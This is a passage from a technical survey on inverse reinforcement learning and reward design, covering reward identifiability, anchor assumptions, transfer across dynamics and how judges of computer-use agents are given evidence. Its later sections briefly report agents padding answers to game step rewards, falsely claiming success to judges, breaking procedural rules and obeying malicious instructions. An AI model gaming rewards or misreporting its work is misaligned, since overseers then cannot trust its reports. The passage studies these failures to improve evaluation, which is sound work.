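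The last condition is that training continues until the agent matches the expert, which no real run achieves exactly. Until then, the score depends partly on the agent's current weaknesses. Fu and colleagues noticed that rewards from the end of training are hard to use to train a new agent from scratch, because they fit the latest policy and have lost the signal that steered earlier ones. To reduce the problem, they also trained the classifier on agent steps from the previous 20 iterations. A new agent begins with the kind of clumsy behaviour that the classifier was last trained on much earlier in the run.

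### Random transitions

Random dynamics cause two problems. One is that AIRL's score depends on where the agent lands, when it should depend only on the state and the action. Suppose each action in the original two-state world does the opposite 10% of the time. The expert now tries for state 1 with probability 0.673, so the score for trying should be log 0.673 = −0.40. With the true reward as g and the true values as h, AIRL's score is −0.31 if the move succeeds and −1.21 if it fails. Only the average is right: 0.9 × (−0.31) + 0.1 × (−1.21) = −0.40. No g and h can give the classifier its ideal answer on every step, so the proof no longer applies. Fu and colleagues describe the score in this case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

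An obvious remedy is to put the average into the score. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, learn a model of the dynamics alongside the reward and use it to replace h(s') with its expected value:

f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[h(s') | s,a] − h(s).

Zhan and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots with random noise added to each interaction. With ten expert trajectories, their method scored 2,509 on a walking robot, against 1,171 for AIRL and 3,109 for the expert. On HalfCheetah it scored 889, against 464 for AIRL and 1,567 for the expert. It used a tenth as many environment steps on these robots. The new reward is only part of the reason, since the method also trains the agent on steps that the learned model generates. Without noise, it scored 6,510 on HalfCheetah, well below the 10,102 of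 a rival method with a state-action reward and no model. They suggest that errors in the learned model accumulated.

They also prove that such errors can distort the reward by at most γ/(1 − γ) × |S| × ε × the largest possible reward, where ε bounds the model's error. With γ = 0.9, 16 states and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.44 times the largest reward, so the model would have to be extremely accurate for the bound to be useful in practice.

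Even with the average, a state-only g can differ from the true reward by potential shaping, because some non-constant potentials may have the same expected value after every action, as in the lottery. Kang calls the requirement that rules out such potentials a completeness condition. Zhan and colleagues' method leaves the reward more ambiguous, because its R depends on the action and can therefore include any potential shaping.

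All their experiments use the same environment for training and testing, so shaping is harmless. Using their reward under new dynamics would also require replacing the learned model. Otherwise, the term E[h(s') | s,a] would keep rewarding each action for where it used to lead, the same error as in the rewired world.

### Demonstrations under several dynamics

Watching the expert in a second environment can remove the ambiguity without restricting the reward to depend only on state. In the rewired two-state world, the expert would head for state 1 with log-odds of 0.9. Under a shaped reward, the log-odds would be 0.9 + 1.8φ, so only φ = 0 fits the expert's behavior in both environments, and the engineer can recover the full state-action reward up to a constant.

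The number of moves the engineer needs to observe depends heavily on how different the second environment is. Suppose the old record is long enough to be exact, and the engineer wants to estimate φ with a standard error of 0.1. About 150 moves are enough in the rewired world, but the world where actions fail 1% of the time takes about 1.5 million, because φ changes the log-odds there by only 0.018 per unit. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a general version of this point. Conditions that guarantee transfer when the engineer knows the experts' exact policies don't guarantee it from demonstrations alone. The paper proves that demonstrations are enough when there are at least two experts whose dynamics differ sufficiently. It also gives a condition for a single expert, but that covers only local changes in the dynamics.

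When demonstrations are hard to collect but the environment is easy to change, the engineer can choose the dynamics under which to watch the expert. A robotics lab, for instance, can vary an object's mass or friction with little effort, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through all the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. They then request each new set of demonstrations under the dynamics that would reveal most about the parts of the reward they know least about. They learn state-action rewards, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's temperature is known.

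The worst loss from using the learned reward under any of the available dynamics shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, regardless of how many dynamics are available. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to transfer equally well. For dynamics outside the available set, the guarantee includes an error that more demonstrations can't remove, because the new environment may depend on a part of the reward that can't be identified from demonstrations under the available dynamics.

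*ConTraIRL* (2026) varies the goal as well as the dynamics. It trains on several combinations of the two, learns separate representations for the goal and the dynamics, and tests the reward on combinations it hasn't seen. This is harder than varying the dynamics alone, because a change in the expert's behaviour could come from either one.

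## Forms between state-only and state-action

A designer may want a reward that penalises effort, can be determined from demonstrations, and still works on the next robot. A full state-action table can penalise effort, which a state-only reward can't, but demonstrations in one environment leave one potential value per state undetermined. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward is guaranteed to transfer to arbitrary new dynamics only if it is known up to a constant. With 16 states, the designer therefore needs 15 more facts about the potentials, because adding the same constant to every potential only shifts all rewards equally. These facts can come from assumptions about the reward or from watching the expert in other environments.

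### A state reward plus an action cost

The simplest assumption is that the reward has the additive form

R(s,a) = g(s) − λc(a).

Here g is a learned state-only reward, c(a) is a cost the designer can compute, such as the sum of squared torques, and λ is the weight on that cost. With 16 states and 4 actions, this form has 17 unknown numbers (16 values of g, plus λ) instead of the 64 in a full state-action table.

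Take the two-state expert who loses 0.5 on every switch, and let c be 1 for "switch" and 0 for "stay". With D = V(1) − V(0), the log-odds of heading for state 1 are 0.9D − λ from state 0 and 0.9D + λ from state 1. The record gives 0.626 and 1.626. Half the difference is λ = 0.5, and the average gives D = 1.126 / 0.9 = 1.251. Staying carries no cost, so the probabilities of staying give the state rewards:

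g(1) − g(0) = log 0.836 − log 0.348 + 0.1 × 1.251 = 1.00.

In the state-only fit to the same expert, this gap was 1.53. The standard error of the λ estimate falls from about 0.28 with 100 moves to about 0.03 with 10,000.

A designer who knows the cost in advance can fix λ and learn only g. One log-odds then determines D, and the other can be used to check the assumed λ. A designer who wrongly fixed λ at 0.3 would get D = 1.03 from state 0 and D = 1.47 from state 1, and the mismatch would reveal an error. The same approach should work in AIRL. If the score includes the known cost, the cost cancels in the comparison between the learned and true scores, and the proof that g is correct still holds.

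The known cost must be in the same units as the reward. Demonstrations show only that a switch costs half as much as the gap between the states. If a switch is known to cost 2 dollars, the gap is worth 4 dollars.

The additive form assumes that an action has the same penalty in every state, and in a small environment the fit may not show when this is false. If the stiff button of the previous section had no penalty in state 0 and a penalty of 1 in state 1, and staying in state 1 earned 0.944 instead of 1, the expert would behave identically. The additive model would fit perfectly with a penalty of 0.5 in both states, because it has two unknowns to fit two log-odds. With 16 states and 4 actions, the model would have to fit 48 log-odds with 15 value differences and one λ, so a wrong assumption would usually produce a bad fit.

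More data won't help separate c from g if the effort that c penalises always changes the state in the same way. In the earlier battery example, a penalty on effort and a reward for remaining charge produce the same behaviour as long as the robot never recharges, so the data can't determine how to split the penalty between c and g. The split matters once the robot gets a charger, so the designer has to decide whether g should take the battery level as an input.

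### A short list of features

A designer can also write the reward as a weighted sum of d chosen features of the state and action, and learn only the weights. One expert's behavior determines the weights up to a constant reward if no non-constant combination of the features amounts to potential shaping. For the same result with two experts who have different dynamics or discounts, Rolland and colleagues require a matrix built from the transition probabilities and the features to have rank 2|S| + d − 1. If no combination of the features is constant and the rank is 2|S| + d, the data also determine the constant.

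The method was tested on a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and its productivity, with 20 levels each, and productivity changes regardless of what the firm does. The true reward is output plus remaining capital minus investment, so it includes an action cost. For an unrestricted state-action reward, two experts gave a matrix of rank 552, below the 799 required. With the three features, the rank was 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, and the method recovered the weights exactly.

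A short list of features isn't always enough to identify their weights. In the two-state world, suppose the only features are being in state 1 and arriving in state 1, with weights w₁ and w₂. The log-odds of heading for state 1 are 0.9w₁ + w₂ from either state, so the original expert's choices determine only that this sum is 0.9. This ambiguity is harmless if the program computes the second feature from the state that actually follows, because the terms then cancel along every path, but not if the feature is "pressing the button that used to lead to state 1".

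The list of features also has to cover everything the expert cares about. Otherwise, the weights on the listed features absorb the effect of whatever is missing, just as the state-only model absorbed the switching cost.

### An anchor action

Economists have a different tradition. They choose an action whose reward they know, or are willing to assume, in every state, and work out all other rewards relative to it. Kang gives the recovery procedure, due to Magnac and Thesmar, for an anchor action whose reward is 0:

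1. In each state, the log-odds between any action and the anchor give the difference between their Q-values.
2. The values follow from V(s) = −log π(anchor|s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,anchor) V(s'). This is a linear equation with exactly one solution.
3. The rewards are R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s').

The second step works because the softmax rule makes Q(s,anchor) equal to V(s) + log π(anchor|s), and the Bellman equation makes it equal to the anchor's reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The anchor's reward is set to zero, so equating the two expressions leaves no unknown reward. If the anchor's reward is known but not zero, the designer keeps it in the equation.

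In the original two-state world, "stay" earns 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. With these values as the anchor, the second step gives V(0) = 1.241 / 0.1 = 12.41 and V(1) = (1 + 0.341) / 0.1 = 13.41. The third step then gives the correct rewards for switching, 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. Dividing by 0.1 magnifies errors. Measuring the probability of staying in state 0 as 0.30 instead of 0.289 changes the inferred reward for switching there from 0 to −0.39. A wrong discount can cause larger errors, and an engineer who assumed γ = 0.5 would infer switching rewards of 0.8 in state 0 and 0.2 in state 1.

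The textbook application is Rust's 1987 model of when to replace a bus engine. The state is the mileage, and the actions are to keep the engine or replace it. Kang treats "replace" as an anchor with a known payoff. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, instead describe Rust as assuming that replacement costs the same at every mileage and that running a bus with zero mileage costs nothing. The replacement cost is then estimated instead of supplied as an input. These assumptions are enough to identify the rewards, because an anchor with an unknown but constant reward determines all other rewards up to that constant, and the zero operating cost determines the constant.

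So an error in the anchor is harmless if it is the same in every state. The risk is that the anchor's true reward varies between states, as it often might. For example, an old engine's resale value may depend on its mileage. In earlier work on shipping, Kalouptsidi used prices for new and demolished ships and found that scrap values varied dramatically with the state of the market.

### What a wrong anchor does

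Suppose the engineer assumes that "stay" earns 0 in both states of the original world. This is wrong by 1 in state 1. The procedure now gives V(0) = 12.41 and V(1) = 3.41, and the rewards are

- R(0,switch) = −0.341 + 12.41 − 0.9 × 3.41 = 9
- R(1,switch) = −1.241 + 3.41 − 0.9 × 12.41 = −9

These rewards reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. But if the two actions swap effects, "switch" keeps the agent in state 0 and earns 9 on every step. The log-odds of moving to state 1 should be 0.9 but are −17.1, so the agent almost never goes there.

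The damage depends on where the anchor action leads. "Stay" repeats the error of 1 forever, which adds up to a wrong potential of −10 for state 1. If "switch" were the anchor, with the same false value of 0 in both states, the agent would alternate between the states and the errors would largely cancel. The wrong potential would be only −0.53, and after the exchange the agent would head for state 1 with probability 0.49, which is still wrong but by much less.

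An assumption about the average reward over all actions still affects which reward is learned. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) generalises the anchor to a known average reward in each state, under any chosen weighting of the actions. An anchor is the case where one action has all the weight. Another common choice weights all actions equally and sets the average to 0. In the two-state world, that choice gives log π up to a constant, the same reward that led the agent to the wrong state most of the time after the exchange. Fixing the average is useful if the engineer has measured it, for instance by recording rewards while a known policy runs.

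Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction. This is fair as long as the goal is to describe the expert's choices, because any such choices are compatible with any anchor. It becomes a factual claim when someone uses the reward to predict behaviour under new conditions. Economists call such predictions counterfactuals, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out which ones a wrong anchor can spoil:

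| Change after learning | Is predicted behaviour still right with a wrong anchor? |
|---|---|
| Adding known amounts to the rewards | Yes |
| Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number | Yes |
| Removing an action, with states and transitions unchanged | Yes |
| Raising one action's cost by a percentage | No, in any model where actions matter for the future |
| Changing the dynamics or the discount | Only under restrictive conditions |

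The first row means that a designer who wants an action penalty but doesn't plan to change the environment can learn any state-action reward that fits, even log π, and subtract the penalty from it. An agent trained on the result behaves exactly as it would under the true reward minus the penalty, because potential shaping has no effect on behaviour, whatever other reward is added to it. In the two-state world, subtracting 1.2 from the reward for every step in state 1 gives log-odds of −0.18 for heading to state 1, under both the true reward and the false anchor.

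A percentage change fails because it depends on a cost's level, which the data don't determine. Rust's exercise of varying the replacement cost has this problem if one reads the change as a percentage increase, but not if one reads it as a fixed sum added to the cost.

Predictions under new dynamics are safe only if every term that was potential shaping in the old environment is still potential shaping in the new one. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, reports that Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014) found important biases in such predictions, and that the bias can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. The two-state agent that avoids state 1 is a small example of this. But Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that if a correctly specified formula describes how rewards depend on something outside the agent's control, such as market demand, predictions for more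 volatile demand remain valid.

They also tested an anchor on real data. An earlier model of American farmland had set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero. They estimated these costs using the resale prices of fields as a measure of the value function, and rejected the zeros. The original and re-estimated models predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, but responses in opposite directions to a change resembling a fertiliser tax. The test depends on assumptions about land markets, but the idea may carry over to other domains. The potentials missing from the demonstrations are differences in value between states, so any measure of what a state is worth can supply them.

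Choosing a different anchor doesn't avoid the problem. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) proves that if models fit the data equally well but disagree about a prediction, the data can't determine which prediction is right under any normalisation.

Weaker assumptions can sometimes replace the anchor. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) shows that restrictions such as monotonicity can narrow down or even determine the rewards. One such restriction is that a farmer's payoff rises with market profitability. In the two-state world, suppose the engineer knows only that switching never earns more than staying. A potential φ for state 1 changes the immediate advantage of switching by −0.9φ in state 0 and by +0.9φ in state 1. The true advantage is zero in both states, so only φ = 0 satisfies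 the restriction, and this determines the whole reward table. For the expert who loses 0.5 per switch, the same restriction allows any φ between −0.56 and 0.56.

Hao and colleagues use such restrictions mainly to estimate the discount factor, which most studies assume to be a value between 0.9 and 0.99. For a group of Iowa farmers who often plant corn two years in a row, they estimate that it is between 0.681 and 0.848.

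### Demonstrations under several dynamics

A designer who doesn't trust any assumption about the reward can look for the missing facts in a second environment. If two experts share a reward but face different dynamics, each state-action pair gives an equation without the reward in it:

log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s'|s,a) V₁(s') = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s'|s,a) V₂(s').

The unknowns are the 2|S| values. Rolland and colleagues put their coefficients in a matrix whose block for each action a is [I − γ₁P₁ₐ, I − γ₂P₂ₐ], where I is the identity matrix and P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ are the transition matrices. The two experts determine the state-action reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. For the two-state world and its version with exchanged actions, the matrix is 4 by 4 and has rank 3, as required.

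Two experts in the same environment can also be enough to determine the reward if one is more patient than the other. The condition for this is the same one that lets a single expert determine a state-only reward. The engineer would have to know both experts' discount factors, which seems hard when the experts are people.

Errors in estimated transition probabilities can make the rank look sufficient when it isn't, so Rolland and colleagues also give a safer test. The matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to failing the rank condition, must exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount, where ε bounds the error in each transition matrix. With the exchanged actions, this singular value is 0.2, and the test allows an error of about 5 percentage points in how often an action fails. If the second environment differs from the first only in that actions fail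 1% of the time, the test allows an error of about 0.4 points.

When actions cannot influence some variables, such as the weather, the reward remains ambiguous no matter how many experts are observed. However, a reward can transfer to a new environment without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with the observed experts works in a new environment if and only if observing an expert there would provide no new information about the reward.

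One example is an agent on a grid where the wind pushes it an extra step. The wind's direction is part of the state, and the agent can't affect it. Data from experts under four different wind distributions did not determine the reward, and further experts added nothing. The learned reward still produced the right behaviour under other wind distributions. Similarly, in the investment model, data from two experts left much of the unrestricted reward undetermined but were enough to predict behaviour when productivity was far more volatile.

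### Nearly optimal experts

All these results assume that the engineer knows the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the rank condition may guarantee little otherwise. Its example has two states, two actions, a discount of 0.9 and a true reward of 1 in state 1. In one environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75. In the other, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.25, except for one action in state 0, which does so with probability 0.25 + β for a small β.

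The first expert chooses at random because its choices have no consequences, and the second expert's choices have almost none. If the engineer recovers the true reward with its sign reversed, the first expert is optimal for that reversed reward and the second is nearly optimal, so a finite record of their choices could easily fail to rule it out. Yet the rank condition holds for every β above zero.

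The paper then uses the reversed reward in a third environment and reports a loss of about 4.81 in discounted return, including the entropy bonus. This figure matches an environment in which the agent can wait in state 0 or move to state 1 and remain there. An agent with the true reward would make the move with probability 0.79 on each step, and one with the reversed reward does so with probability 0.04. (The paper's formula for the third environment puts the choice in state 1 instead, where the loss would be about 1.1.)

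The paper replaces the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. The potential shaping terms of an environment form a subspace of all possible rewards, and the subspaces of any two environments both contain the constant rewards. The second principal angle, θ, measures how far apart the two subspaces are, ignoring that shared direction. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, the loss in any other environment is at most ε̂ / (c sin²(θ/2)), where c is a constant.

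θ is 84 degrees for the two-state world and the version with exchanged actions. For the version where actions fail 1% of the time, θ is 0.57 degrees, which makes the bound about 18,000 times larger if the constant stays the same. The angle is useful for comparing candidate environments, but the bound is too loose to plan with. Two of its factors alone multiply to about 2 trillion for soft-optimal experts at temperature 1, with a discount of 0.9, two actions and rewards of at most 1.

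In the paper's experiments, two experts crossed a grid, each with wind from a different direction. Stronger wind made their environments differ more, and the learned reward then transferred better to a third wind direction and to a grid with its actions reassigned.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

The method of Villin and colleagues first goes through all the available environments, then picks the most informative ones. It judges how informative an environment is by estimating how much the expert's policy there would change if each part of the reward changed. If a change to the reward wouldn't affect the policy, demonstrations in that environment can't reveal it.

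For a given number of demonstrations, the bound on the worst loss over the available environments grows at least as fast as d², where d is the number of independent reward parameters that the environments can together reveal. If the environments are instead used in turn, the number of environments replaces one factor of d in the bound. The advantage over taking turns is therefore greatest when there are many environments and most are redundant.

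Their main experiment used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method got 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments and then faced 1,000 new ones. In the "evenly different" sets, every pair of environments was about equally informative, while the "unevenly different" sets mixed similar and isolated ones. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
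|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the evenly different sets, most of the gain comes from using several environments, and choosing among them adds little. Choosing matters more in the unevenly different sets. The last two rows show that an unrestricted state-action reward learned from a single environment did worse on new dynamics than a copy of the expert's policy, which is a reason for concern about learning such a reward from one environment.

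The method did better without the first phase that its guarantee requires, so the theory is probably too cautious. In a second experiment with 100 mazes, active choice from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. The method often chose mazes with no solution. If the expert can't reach any goal and wanders at random, the engineer learns that all the squares the expert can reach are worth the same.

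These are small environments with a table entry for every state and action, and the method must compute an optimal policy for each environment every time it updates the reward. *ConTraIRL* uses neural networks on simulated robots, but it learns from records of states without actions, and its reward has no action input. A designer who needs an effort penalty on such a robot would still have to measure the effort and add the penalty separately.

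## Inputs of reward models for language models, software agents and robots

When states are texts, screenshots or videos, a designer still has to choose what the reward model receives. The choice between the three forms disappears for text but remains for software agents and robots. Their observations also often leave out part of the state, which is a further problem.

### Why R(s,a) and R(s') coincide for text

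A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old state with that token added. For example, if the state is "The cat" and the model adds "sat", the next state is "The cat sat". The last token of the next state is the action and the rest is the old state, so R(s,a), R(s') and R(s,a,s') all receive the same information.

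*VeriGate* (2026) writes the reward for a step as a function of the prompt, the earlier steps and the current step, which looks like R(s,a). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a function of the prompt and all steps so far, which looks like R(s'). These are the same function, and they differ in practice only when a step is longer than one token, because a model that receives the bare text then also needs to know where the last step begins.

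In other environments, demonstrations could determine a state-only reward up to a constant, but they can't do this for text. Each text has only one predecessor, so two texts are linked only if they differ only in the last token. "The cat sat" is linked to "The cat ran" but not to "The dog sat", and R(s') is therefore as ambiguous as R(s,a). This ambiguity does little harm as long as the model only writes, because adding a token to a text always has the same result. It could matter when the text is a command to other software, whose response may change.

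### Scoring the answer or the steps

For text, designers must instead choose whether to score only the result or also the steps that lead to it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines an outcome reward model as one that gives a complete response a single score, and a process reward model as one that scores each reasoning step separately. An outcome reward model is a reward function R(s') that equals zero until the text is finished.

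How much text a reward model receives and how often it gives a score are separate choices. For example, one solution to 3 × (4 + 5) reads "4 + 5 = 9, and 3 × 9 = 28", and another reads "4 + 5 = 8, and 3 × 8 = 27". Checking only the final answer gives the first solution 0 and the second 1. Checking each step finds one correct step out of two in the first solution and none in the second. An outcome model that receives the whole solution could also detect the two cancelling errors in the second, but it would still output only one score for the whole solution.

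*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared the two kinds of reward by training small language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and testing them on 1,319 questions:

| Reward during training | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.13% |
| Answer only | 53.75% |
| Answer 0.9, steps 0.1 | 49.30% |
| Answer 0.5, steps 0.5 | 57.40% |
| Answer 0.1, steps 0.9 | 61.10% |
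| Steps only | 63.73% |

The ten-point lead of step rewards is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. But giving the steps a small weight did worse than giving them none, which is odd if step rewards simply help. Differences of four or five points may be due to chance in training.

Step rewards also helped agents that analyse data. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), an agent trained with them answered 78.73% of questions correctly on one benchmark and 64.84% on another, more than an agent trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-trained agent's choices became much less varied after 200 training steps, and its reward stopped rising.

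*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) held the reward model fixed and changed only how it was used. The task was to find the questions that a language model struggles with. Scoring step by step gave an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for scoring whole solutions. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that get flagged.)

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that, compared with outcome models, process models require someone to label every step, carry over less easily to new domains, and are more prone to rewarding length. A model trained on such a reward can exploit this last weakness by padding its answers. If every correct step earns 1, a three-step proof earns 3, and the same proof padded with three trivial but correct steps earns 6.

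### Whether the last screen is enough

A computer-use agent operates a computer by clicking, typing and running commands. Engineers often train it using a judge, typically a language model that accepts images, which decides whether a run fulfilled the user's instruction. *CUARewardBench* (2025) describes a run as a sequence of screenshots, actions and the agent's written reasons for them. The judge can receive any part of this record.

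The last screenshot should be enough to judge whether an agent followed an instruction such as "open the display settings and turn on dark mode". In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 278 difficult runs and found 123 that a judge could decide from a single well-chosen screenshot.

Suppose the agent deletes one of the user's files and then restores it. In the two-state world, let state 1 mean that the file exists and state 0 that it is missing. A judge that receives only the final state can't distinguish this run from one in which the agent left the file alone. A state-only reward collected at every step distinguishes them, because over three steps it totals 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 for leaving the file alone and 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81 for deleting and restoring it. So the judge needs the intermediate states here, but not the actions.

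The same thing happens with digital tokens on a blockchain. An owner can give someone else permission to transfer a token and later revoke that permission, but the other person could take the token in between. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested two graders on 254 runs with a known violation, in which the agent granted and later revoked such a permission. A grader that compares only the start and end of a run missed 239 of the violations, while one that checked every transaction caught all 254. In the evaluation of 15 language models on the benchmark's 213 test tasks, grading by the final state missed 63 failures.

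Some rules concern actions that leave no trace in any state of the environment. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service conversations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) that had perfect scores for the final database and final message. In 48 of them, the agent broke at least one procedural rule. The benchmark's rules required confirmations and checks, for example, and forbade writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Many of these violations are harmless, but a judge needs the action log to find them.

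A designer may also want to judge an agent's conduct separately from its success. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives each run a process score and an outcome label. If a login wall stops the agent, the outcome counts as a failure even if the agent reports the problem clearly, because the user didn't get what they asked for. The outcome also counts as a failure if the shopping cart contains extra items.

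### When the screen hides the state

Even all the screenshots and actions together may not show whether an agent completed its task. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an agent that had to turn on "Do Not Disturb". It clicked the switch, the menu closed, and the desktop came back. None of the screenshots shows whether the click worked, and the action log records where the agent clicked, not what the click did.

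*OpenComputer* (2026) reports that many conditions for success are stored inside applications, and equips each application with a program that reads them. *VeriCUA* (2026) concludes that judges have to gather further evidence by interacting with the environment. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, a second agent does this by inspecting the system after the run. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that such inspection raised verdict accuracy from 84.7% to 92.9% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

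Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, measured how much each source of evidence contributes. They used the same language model as judge throughout and looked for harm done by agents. One version received the instruction, the actions and the agent's final message. Another received none of these but could inspect the environment after the run. The table shows the share of harmful runs that each version caught:

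| Test environment | Harmful runs | Record of the run | Final state | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% |
| Browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% |
| Desktop (OS-Harm) | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% |

The two judges missed different failures. In one browser task, the agent saved a decoy payment card in place of the user's, and in the record this looks like an ordinary save. In some desktop tasks, the agent obeyed a malicious instruction but left the computer unchanged, so the final state contains no evidence that it obeyed. The desktop labels came from people who had read the record, so they probably favour the judge that received it.

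Using both judges can also increase false alarms. On 86 harmless desktop runs, the record judge raised 6 false alarms and the state judge 14, so flagging a run when either judge raises an alarm would wrongly flag at least 14 of them.

### When more input makes the judge worse

As an alternative, Setia and colleagues gave a single judge both the record and the final state. This judge missed more harm than the judge with only the final state. It also investigated less, making 12.6 tool calls per run on the desktop tasks, compared with 24.1 for the state judge. Apparently it stopped investigating sooner because the record already offered an explanation of what had happened.

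*Claw-Eval* (2026) found something similar. A judge with the full transcript missed 12 of 27 safety violations. When it also had the server's audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. Simple programs that checked the parameters of each tool call found the violations it missed. The transcript already contained the evidence, so the problem was how the judge used it.

Extra screenshots can also make a judge less accurate. Wan and colleagues tested a judge on their 123 single-screenshot cases, always including the decisive image. As they added other screenshots from the same run, the judge's F1 fell from 68 to 61 and its precision from 56 to 45, so it accepted more failed runs. Adding noise images of the same length did not lower the score. The judge was a fairly small 8-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might do better. Wan and colleagues' own system first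 turns the run into a short text timeline of actions and changes, then looks up screenshots one at a time.

The agent's own account is a particularly risky input. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs that people had labelled. On the 284 hardest runs, even the best judge was right less than 70% of the time, and the average judge was right 52% of the time. The judges relied more on the agent's narrative than on the screen, and often accepted runs in which the agent wrongly claimed success, so a reward model with this weakness would train an agent to write convincing reports.

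Still, many current evaluations give the judge the whole run. The judge in *MyPCBench* (2026) receives every screenshot and the complete action history, but it answers only one narrow question at a time, with an average of 6.5 questions per task. *SEAgent* (2025) argues that judging the whole run is more natural and reliable than judging the final state.

It is hard to find a comparison of inputs in which nothing else varies. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, report the following results for an 8-billion-parameter model on tasks that people carried out on Ubuntu:

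| Input besides the instruction | Resolution | Trained as a judge? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot, short action list | 720p | No | 55.0% |
| First and last screenshots, detailed action list | 720p | No | 58.5% |
| All screenshots, no actions | 360p | No | 48.5% |
| Video with one frame per step, no actions | 720p | No | 69.0% |
| Video with one frame per step, no actions | 720p | Yes | 84.0% |

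Song and colleagues conclude that dense video works better than a few snapshots. At the same resolution and without special training, video leads by about ten points, although the prompts also differed. Training adds another 15 points. The failed examples in this set are also unusual, because most are successful demonstrations paired with the wrong instruction, a mismatch that video shows clearly.

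The Mac and Windows results are no use for comparing the screenshot judges with the video models. The published precision and recall imply that about 75% of the runs were successes in the tests of the screenshot judges, but only 50% in the tests of the video models. A judge that always answered "success" would have been about 75% accurate in the screenshot tests.

These judges give one verdict per run, but an agent can also learn from scores for single steps. Wan and colleagues trained an agent to edit presentations. Adding the average step score to the verdict raised its success on test tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. Repeated runs typically differed by about two points, so the gain suggests, but doesn't prove, that step scores help. When they instead credited each step with its own score, the change in success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points across six settings, with no gain on average.

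### Deriving rewards from states

Two methods from March 2026 avoid training a model to score steps. Both calculate the reward from states, but they measure progress differently.

RewardFlow, by Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RewardFlow*, compares many attempts at the same task. It treats equivalent situations in different attempts as one state and draws a graph of all the moves between states. A state that is d steps from a success in this graph gets the potential 0.9^d, and a state with no known path to success gets 0. The reward for a step is

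R(s,s') = Φ(s') − Φ(s).

Suppose a shopping agent is on a page three steps from a completed purchase, with a potential of 0.729. Moving to a page two steps away, with a potential of 0.81, earns 0.081, and going back loses the same amount. The agent can earn the 0.081 even if it later buys the wrong thing, as long as another attempt succeeded from that page. Because the potentials cancel along a path, going round in circles earns nothing in total, so the agent can't collect more reward by padding its path with extra steps, as it could with a fixed reward per correct step. But this reward has no action input, so it can't penalise a paid search that leads to the same page as a free one.

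In training, RewardFlow compares these rewards only between actions taken from the same state, and combines the comparison with the success or failure of the whole attempt. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 75.5% of the time when trained with both the step rewards and the outcome, 59.4% with only the outcome, and 7.0% with only the step rewards. The untrained model succeeded 13.5% of the time. Step rewards alone may have done worse partly because when only one attempt visits a state, there is nothing to compare its action with.

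Part of the gain comes from how RewardFlow defines a state. In a separate experiment on ALFWorld, GiGPO, an earlier method that also compares actions from matching states, scored 75.2%. It scored 78.6% with RewardFlow's state matching and invalid-action filtering, and RewardFlow itself scored 82.8%. The graph distance matters too. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, success fell from 49.5% to 33.6% when Feng and colleagues replaced the shortest path with an average over neighbouring states.

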